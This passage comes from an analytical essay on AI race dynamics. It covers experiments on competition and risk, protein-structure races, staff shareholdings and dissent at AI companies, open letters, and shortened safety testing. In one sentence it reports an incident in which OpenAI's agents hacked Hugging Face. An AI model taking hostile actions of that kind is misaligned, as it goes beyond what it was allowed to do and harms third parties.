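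This may be partly because a single unsafe choice can win the race. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe gets 9 points from the rounds and half of the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10% chance of losing those points, so this player can expect about 99. A large prize therefore makes some risk worthwhile in all three groups.

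### Copying the rival

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for other patterns. Searches like this can turn up coincidences, so these patterns need to be tested on new participants.

The clearest pattern is that people copied their rivals. In the most detailed analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so (coefficient 0.607), enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. In a simpler analysis, the odds were 2.3 times as high. In the type of analysis registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, they were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

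The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and stops being significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Players usually get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the habits that led to it.

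People who chose Unsafe in the first round had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing it later, compared with other players. The ratio falls to 1.2 and is only marginally significant once the analysis accounts for the rival's moves and the players' positions.

Copying could help to slow a race as well as speed it up, because a safe move also made a safe reply more likely. This roughly fits the prediction by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution. But the players saw every move immediately, whereas AI companies can keep their most capable models secret.

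This experiment also leaves out the hazard externality that matters so much in Gan's model, because a reckless winner could lose a few pounds but couldn't harm anyone else. Every participant had a rival, so there is no way to tell how many would have chosen Unsafe without one.

### Rushing to guess first

*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) compared people with and without a rival. Participants gathered data to answer a question, and could guess early or collect more data to improve their accuracy. Some received a reward for every correct guess, while others could lose the reward to a competitor who answered first.

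The participants with competitors gathered less information and made less accurate guesses, as Tiokhin and Derex had predicted. The experiment found no clear evidence that competition also made people work harder. It is better evidence that competition reduces care than anything in the Safe and Unsafe game, although participants who made a mistake lost only a reward.

### Biologists competing for credit

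Structural biologists compete mainly for credit. They work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They can rarely patent these shapes, and the first team to publish one gets most of the credit. Credit also helps scientists win grants and jobs, so money still matters indirectly.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 newly solved structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive records when teams collected and submitted their data, along with objective measures of each structure's quality, such as its level of detail. Hill and Stein used facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure. They called this prediction the structure's potential.

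Scientists finished structures near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) about two and a half months sooner than structures near the bottom (the 10th), a reduction of 11%. The quality of the high-potential structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that is a drop from the middle to the bottom quarter. High-potential structures were also about 60% more likely to have two teams racing to publish them.

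To check whether important proteins were harder to work on, Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each structure, which predicts difficulty. The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. They also compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job was to map many proteins and share the data. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to race.

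The structural genomics groups also did worse on high-potential proteins, but by less. After subtracting this smaller drop, Hill and Stein attribute a quality gap of 0.4 standard deviations and a time saving of about four months to competition. They consider this estimate conservative because these groups may have competed a little too.

A simpler comparison gives a less clear result. Proteins that two teams were actually racing to publish took about five months less than others, but their quality was hardly any lower. Hill and Stein argue that scientists react to the rivals they fear, and that the archive reveals only some of the actual rivals. They therefore also compared human proteins, which attract more competition, with those of other species. This comparison showed a large effect on quality, but it assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because of competition.

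Competition for credit may have slowed the release of data overall. The structural genomics groups, which weren't competing in this way, submitted their structures about a year sooner after collecting the data than ordinary laboratories did, partly because they often didn't write a paper. Scientists in the ordinary laboratories hurried to beat their rivals, but they usually kept their data private until they had a paper ready.

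### Asking scientists what they would do

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others that this was unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17.

The biologists who expected competition also planned fewer checks, such as repeating important experiments, but their score was only 3.4% lower. They might have meant to save the rest of the time by working longer hours or putting off other projects. They might also have been reluctant to admit they would cut corners. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers in several sciences gave broadly similar results, although fewer than one in ten of the people contacted completed it.

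### The cost of repairing rushed work

Other teams later improved many of the rushed structures and closed about three quarters of the quality gap. But a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, and the first improvement took about three years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The higher figure includes every repeated structure, even those that scientists would have repeated anyway.

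An AI company can often fix a product by updating it, without repeating all the work. Rushing may therefore be less of a problem in AI than in structural biology if it only leads to a mediocre product, but an update can't undo serious harm that has already happened.

### What second place costs

Hill and Stein measured the reward for being first in a separate study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025). They found 1,611 races in which two or more teams had submitted structures of the same or a very similar protein to the archive before any of them published. The losing team had already finished its work when the winner's structure appeared, so the difference in the teams' success was largely due to the order of publication.

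The losing papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals. They still got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so the races were not winner-take-all. Losing also reduced citations to the scientists' later work by 20%, and by 34% for those early in their careers.

An existing reputation affected citations more than winning did. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received 46%. Winning raised either laboratory's share by 11 percentage points, but the well-known winner's share was 19 points higher than the obscure winner's.

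In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents greatly overestimated the danger of coming second. They thought a losing paper would get 59% fewer citations, and they put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, when the archive suggests it is about 3%.

This matters for the models because people respond to the prize they think they can win. If AI executives overestimate how much they would lose by coming second as much as these biologists did, they could race hard for a much smaller prize than the one in Gan's model. Better information might then slow them down even if the actual rewards stayed the same.

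### Rank and risk-taking

In tournament experiments, participants choose how much risk to take while competing for a prize. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise earlier research, which found that people often take more risk when it could improve their relative position, when they are unlikely to win otherwise, and when the winner gets more of the money. The results also vary with the rules, the participants' gender and whether they have won before.

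*Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Michael Kirchler, Florian Lindner and Utz Weitzel, 2018) separates the effect of rank from that of pay. In its experiments, 657 finance professionals and 432 students made investment decisions. Professionals who were doing badly took more risk when they could see a ranking, even if it didn't affect their pay. Students took more risk only when their pay depended on their rank. Experiments on students may therefore understate how much status affects people whose careers depend on it.

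In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) found a related pattern among competitive weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt. Those just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. This is stronger evidence about falling behind than the AI race experiment, since the athletes were experienced and cared about the result. But an athlete who fails a lift can lose a medal and doesn't endanger the public, so the study is weak evidence about how people treat risks to others.

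### Playing at an AI race

Some people who work in AI have played Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that simulates an AI race. Teams, usually four, represent governments and technology companies. They choose policies, negotiate with each other and invest in AI research, sometimes in secret. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three organisers learned from 43 games. In at least ten games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and four games were for AI companies. When research was public, the companies in the game almost always began to race. They often emphasised safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Players also made agreements to slow down and then secretly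 broke them.

The rules explain some of this. Each team had victory conditions, and the designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The same three people helped create the game, decided the outcomes of many moves and wrote about the results. They had completed their standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers' views may have influenced the stories.

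The players' deception is more informative than the race itself, because no rule required them to promise safety and then neglect it. It suggests that even people who know about AI risks can find this strategy natural when told to win. But they knew it was a game and that nobody would suffer if they lost.

### From these studies to AI companies

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied competition among people who develop frontier AI. The participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's study were 28 years old on average, 44% of them came from South Africa, and they played for a few pounds. An AI executive has far more to gain or lose, has years to think, and makes decisions with a board, lawyers and safety staff. These colleagues might prevent a reckless choice, or might press for one if they own shares.

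Biologists are better stand-ins for AI developers because they are trained professionals making real decisions over months or years, with their reputations at stake. Hill and Stein suggest that their findings should apply in fields where people agree on which projects are valuable, where coming second is a serious disadvantage, and where less time leads to worse work. The first two conditions probably hold in frontier AI. The third applies to safety testing that takes a long time, but less to testing that a company can speed up with more staff or computers.

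Competition shortened the biologists' projects by less than it shortens AI development in the models. It saved two to five months on projects that averaged about 20 months. In Gan's main scenario, development takes about three times as long without the prize. The comparison is rough because Hill and Stein compared projects with more and less competition and had no group of ordinary laboratories working without a prize. Biologists also can't speed up an experiment nearly as much as an AI company can speed up research by moving computers away from other work.

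None of these studies tests what people do when winning could cause a disaster for everyone. An experiment could test this by giving several players a shared fund that one player's unsafe choice might destroy, and randomly varying the prize for coming first. If the participants were staff from AI companies, it would test Gan's main prediction much more directly, though the stakes would still be small.

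## Wealth, prestige and dissent among AI developers

Staff at the leading AI companies have far more at stake than the players in any of these experiments. Several hundred people at Anthropic may each hold shares worth more than $100 million. More than a thousand employees across the industry have asked for a way to slow AI down, and a few have resigned in alarm. Money has evidently not stopped everyone from speaking out, but most of those who say they are worried still work on AI.

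### What Anthropic's founders stand to gain

Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the IPO price of $83, each stake was worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at that price, as Canelakes reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided when to give the money or to whom.

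A founder who keeps the pledge will still have about $4 billion. If a one-year delay to all of Anthropic's profits reduced the company's value by 9%, as estimated earlier, each founder's stake would lose about $1.8 billion. Charities would bear more than $1.4 billion of that loss, and the founder would bear less than $400 million. The pledge therefore removes most of a founder's selfish reason to oppose a delay, if the founder means to keep it.

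Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) describes how effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using evidence and reasoning, influenced Anthropic's early staff. They hope to spend part of their fortunes on reducing the dangers of AI, which gives them a charitable reason to want a high share price.

The founders also each planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares in the IPO, according to Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*. At the final price, those shares are worth about $275 million, enough to make a person rich for life whatever happens to AI. They make up only 1.4% of each founder's stake, and restrictions on selling the rest last for up to a year.

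### Staff shares

Many employees hold stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. The average price for Anthropic's options was $2.91, so each had a paper gain of about $80 at the IPO. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* puts the total paper gain at $119 billion at the end of September. About $73 billion of that had vested, meaning the holders had worked at Anthropic long enough to earn it. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024 that were worth about $1.1 billion at the IPO price.

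The prospectus doesn't disclose how this wealth is divided among Anthropic's employees. The Business Times cites two firms that follow private companies. Hill estimates that 598 employees, not counting the founders, each hold at least $100 million, and Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have vested shares worth at least $1 million. Nobody outside the firms has verified the models behind these figures.

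Staff can't turn most of this into cash yet. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and can sell up to another 35% after Anthropic reports its annual results. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must do so 60 days ahead, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule discourages insider trading, and it prevents an employee who learns of an alarming test result from quickly selling before the public hears about it. A safety delay in the next few months would therefore cost staff more than a delay after they had sold some shares and bought other investments.

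People who sold early missed much larger gains. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that in April 2026, shareholders including current and former employees sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for $4.66 billion. Seven months later those shares were worth $14.9 billion. Shareholders who saw this have a reason to keep their shares in the hope of further gains.

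About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its donation-matching programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. With a three-to-one match, a fall in the share price costs the employee's chosen charity four times as much as it would without the match.

Wealth can also make people more independent. An engineer with $5 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle, while one with a mortgage and no vested shares may not be able to.

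### Pay at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI has also made many employees rich. In October 2025, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported later that year that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no shares. The company has moved as fast as its rivals under him, which is some evidence against the theory that personal shareholdings determine the pace of development. Altman may still have wanted fame, power or the benefits of AI, and he had investors to satisfy.

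In 2025, Meta tried to catch up with the leading AI developers by offering researchers very high pay. The New York Times reported that it offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years after he turned down about half that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that these were not simply signing bonuses.

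Meta's shares have traded publicly since 2012, so its staff can sell them as they vest, except during certain restricted periods. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising. A researcher there would probably lose much less from an industry-wide slowdown than one at Anthropic or OpenAI, whose savings depend on the value of a single AI company.

AI companies compete intensely for staff. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for experienced software engineers, not including shares. High pay doesn't necessarily speed up the whole field, though. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, Meta gains the labor that OpenAI loses. Total labor grows only if the money draws people from other work or persuades them to work longer hours.

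### The question about worthless stock

Anthropic has tried to find out which applicants care mainly about money. According to Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Other applicants recalled a more general question about safety and revenue. A former employee said interviewers work from suggestions, not a script. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reportedly doubted whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

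The question is a poor test, because a clever applicant can guess the answer Anthropic wants. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. One applicant wrote on an anonymous website that they had admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. If that is typical, the question may screen out some honest people along with the greedy ones.

### Nobel prizes

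In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. David Baker of the University of Washington won the other half for designing new proteins. Hassabis's quarter of the prize money was worth about $260,000. That is less than the lowest salary in Anthropic's advertisement for engineers, so the value of a Nobel Prize to somebody in this industry is almost entirely prestige.

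DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, the archive in which Hill and Stein found biologists rushing to be first. It then published AlphaFold's predictions for anyone to use. DeepMind, a for-profit company, was evidently willing to fund research that brought it more prestige than revenue. Prestige also helps a company recruit, since scientists want to work where they might win prizes. But nobody has shown that the prizes made any AI company work faster.

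Prestige can also help a critic. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for early work on neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he warned in his Nobel banquet speech that companies seeking short-term profit would not put safety first. His scientific standing gave the warning an audience that few employees could have reached.

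### The Navier-Stokes rivalry

OpenAI's contest with Anthropic in mathematics shows haste more clearly. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000 to anyone who settles a basic question about them. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI took up one of the institute's prize problems after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had solved it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. Its researchers phoned each other excitedly and celebrated in the company's chat channels.

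Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and that a dispute over credit followed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, but the company says prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force.

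If the report about the rumours is right, news of a rival's success was enough to change what OpenAI worked on. The prize money can hardly have mattered to a company that was losing more than $10 billion a quarter. But both companies were planning to sell shares to the public, and a famous result is good publicity, so the episode doesn't show whether they wanted credit or money. Rushing led to poor work on protein structures but not here, because a computer checked every step of the proof, and safety testing has no equivalent check.

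### Wanting to slow down together

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei appeared together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace than he expected would be better for society, but would require coordination. Amodei also wanted more time, but argued that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He added that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could work it out.

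In this explanation, foreign rivals are a bigger cause than profit. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, which suggests that American companies could delay briefly and still be ahead. But a delay of a month or two by Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have let OpenAI overtake them. In his answer, Amodei left out this competition among American companies, which may matter more from day to day.

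Six months later, many of the industry's employees made a similar appeal. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It adds that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Nolan points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the statement doesn't ask any company to slow down now.

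The first version of the open letter had 1,224 signatures, and 100 more people had signed by 2 August. The signatories include Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi notes that SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.

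| | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These percentages are rough, since LinkedIn listed more people at Anthropic in July than the prospectus counted in September. They also don't mean that nine in ten Anthropic employees disagreed. Some may not have seen the statement by then, and its organisers seem to have focused on senior people.

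Anthropic's staff had very large shareholdings at risk, yet they signed the statement at about three times the rate of OpenAI's staff. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that owning shares is enough to keep employees silent, though Anthropic probably also hires more people who worry about AI. Signing didn't take much courage either, because both companies endorsed the statement and it asks for research on a possible slowdown, which costs nobody any revenue.

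The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down because nobody is willing to stop alone. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed but opposed a stop and promised to fight a permanent pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, criticised the statement for softening the danger. Soares argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, they would not begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. The softer wording is probably part of why so many people signed.

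### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". The website where he posted it counted more than 115 million views. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that its shares start to vest after six. He therefore left with no Anthropic shares, but he still owns some in OpenAI.

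In the interview with Mills, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. His resignation is therefore not proof that the company was already doing so. Coxon also thought that people inside Anthropic sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, and that this fear helped them justify pressing ahead.

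According to NDTV Profit's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026), Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't fully absorbed what is at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understand the risks but have convinced themselves that a less careful rival would carry on without them. If he is right, better information about the dangers might change behaviour at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging. Benton thinks luck is part of why Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

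Benton wants developers to report accidents and near misses, disclose how far they have automated their own research, and let outsiders check that they meet minimum standards. He was about to join METR, which carries out such checks. METR would gain from these rules, but he gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world to work there.

Some employees have spoken out and stayed at their companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Drake Thomas, another safety employee at Anthropic, wrote that he would destroy his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

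### Fears that employees won't put their names to

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports on interviews with more than two dozen people who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

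OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it may hold back even when this costs money, and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither company directly answered the accusation about profits in its reply.

Two dozen people are a tiny fraction of these companies' workforce, and the report doesn't show how many others disagree. Fearing that executives will choose profits is also different from having seen them do it. The sources' anonymity makes their motives harder to check, but it also means they gained no fame from talking.

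### What outside experts think of the race

People outside the companies are also concerned about competition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries who worked in universities, governments, companies and civil society. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

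Participants rated 24 risks over the next five years, including competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe AI. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, at the top of the list and level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments continued as they were, and about a 7% chance if both took practical and cost-effective precautions.

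That large fall suggests that the experts didn't see the race as unstoppable. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with high ratings have more room to fall. They also didn't define "practical" precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

The probabilities are opinions and are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk tend to be worried about it, and specialists often give higher odds of extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The financial threshold is also much easier to reach than the human one, so 16.6% is not the chance of a million deaths. The study does show that concern about the race extends well beyond people who could profit from making AI sound powerful.

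### Marketing, self-interest or a real bind

Some critics believe the companies' warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound impressive. Hindustan Times reports that sceptics also suspected a financial motive for September's calls to slow down, because OpenAI and Anthropic faced rising costs and might have wanted to delay their IPOs.

Anthropic's prospectus mentions the danger to humanity only briefly and makes the company sound as normal as possible, thezvi found. If warnings of catastrophe were a way to sell shares, they should have been prominent there. Legal advice may explain some of that caution, and a warning could still impress customers or recruits. But marketing is a poor explanation for why someone would resign and give up shares, or complain anonymously about their own managers.

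A more plausible motive is a desire for rules that protect the leading companies, since today's leaders might stay ahead if everybody had to slow down. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, that took place in the same month as *Pacing the Frontier*. Microsoft organised a letter arguing that concentrating AI in a few closed models was itself dangerous. Anthropic did not sign it. Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another), though he said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

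A crackdown on distillation might keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile governments, and would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators. Readers can't tell from the proposal which reason matters more. OpenAI both signed the open-weight letter and endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which would be odd if its main aim were to shut out competitors. Employees at Meta and at start-ups with no leading model to protect signed *Pacing the Frontier* too.

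The companies say that each would like to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone. This matches the models of racing firms, in which even sincere and well-informed managers may hurry. It is also the most convenient explanation for anyone who wants to continue. A manager who is really trapped and one who is glad of the excuse would both give it, but the trapped one should be willing to give up more to change the situation, for instance by letting rivals inspect the company's work or by supporting a law that reduces its revenue.

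People like Coxon and Benton gave up money or a prestigious job, which is good evidence that their alarm is sincere. The evidence is weaker for executives, since most of their warnings have required little sacrifice. A person can also have several of these motives at once. Amodei could be truly frightened of AI, glad of the publicity, and pleased that the rules he thinks necessary would hurt his competitors.

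### Who joins and who stays

An AI company's staff are a self-selected group of people who understand AI. People who think the work is unacceptable mostly don't apply, and people who think AI is overrated have little reason to accept shares whose value depends on its success. Anthropic attracts people who think AI is both very powerful and very dangerous. Takvim counts at least 50 current and former employees, including Coxon and Amodei, who have promised to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities.

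The share of worried employees also falls when they leave at a higher rate than their colleagues. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried. If a third of them resign in a year, along with 5% of the other 700, then 200 of the remaining 865 employees are worried. That is 23%, down from 30%, although nobody has changed their mind. The people who remain then make the next decision about whether to go ahead. Hiring can reverse this if the company looks for worried people, but Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, and its chief executive has questioned the motives of the newer employees.

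Worried employees may also stay for good reasons. A safety researcher who leaves can no longer test the company's models or argue with its managers. Staff can be powerful as a group, as when OpenAI's employees helped restore Altman after the board dismissed him in 2023. But it is easy for employees to conclude that they can do more good from inside when leaving would cost them millions of dollars.

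Rewards could therefore keep development going without corrupting anyone's judgement, just by making people who are comfortable with the work slightly more likely to join and stay.

### Speaking against one's interest

Companies can use employees' shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused to sign even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report. Until then, the public had probably heard too little from former employees with complaints.

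People sometimes speak anyway because they value other things more than the money. If Hubinger's estimate is right, there is a more than 10% chance that everyone will be dead within a decade and an AI developer's shares will be worthless, so keeping quiet to protect the shares makes little sense. Money also matters less to somebody who already has a lot. And a person who resigns over safety can gain respect, media attention and job offers from organisations that share their concerns, which partly make up for any money they lose. Giving up money is good evidence that a person believes a warning, but the warning may still be wrong.

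For most employees, speaking out costs much less than slowing development would. If an employee owns $20 million of shares and posts a warning that lowers the share price by 0.1%, the employee loses $20,000. A one-year delay that lowered the company's value by 9% would cost the same person $1.8 million. An employee can therefore be sincere in posting the warning and still hesitate to support the delay.

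## How AI companies have acted under competition

AI companies, like their employees, lose far less by warning about the technology than by delaying it, so their decisions are better evidence than their statements. Since 2022, developers have rushed out products after rivals' launches and weakened some of their safety promises, citing competition. But OpenAI has also twice paused some of its training unilaterally while its competitors kept releasing models.

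### Google after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but had given the public only limited demonstrations of it. CNBC reported that in December Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff the company was moving more cautiously than a start-up because wrong answers could do more damage to its reputation.

Google's caution didn't last long. The New York Times reported that its managers had declared a "code red", and later described an internal plan to speed up product reviews and reconsider how much risk to accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented one built on OpenAI's technology. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. In April, Bloomberg reported that a Google manager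 had overruled colleagues who thought Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. The manager replied that senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

This is close to a before-and-after comparison, because Google's staff and technology hardly changed in those three months while its competition changed abruptly. But ChatGPT also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes, which would have given Google a reason to launch Bard even if OpenAI had gone out of business in January.

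### Less time for testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into one week and had planned the launch party before knowing the results. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

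In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving people days to test its new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous abilities had been found only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, a safety manager at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

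Automation probably explains some of the change, since a computer can put thousands of test questions to a model in an afternoon. It is less helpful for finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

### Clauses about competitors

A safety policy is a developer's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High level, and must also have them during development if the model reaches the Critical level.

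In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed, and only if it judged that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

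The reasoning is that strict safeguards prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. This also makes the third condition easy to meet when OpenAI would want to use the clause, because a second unprotected model adds much less danger than the first. If every developer reasoned this way, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of the clause and quotes a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks.

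When OpenAI wrote the clause, the danger was mostly hypothetical. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its evaluations had found that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had similarly warned in its own policy that it might not follow its rules if other developers didn't adopt comparable ones.

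### Anthropic's pledge to pause

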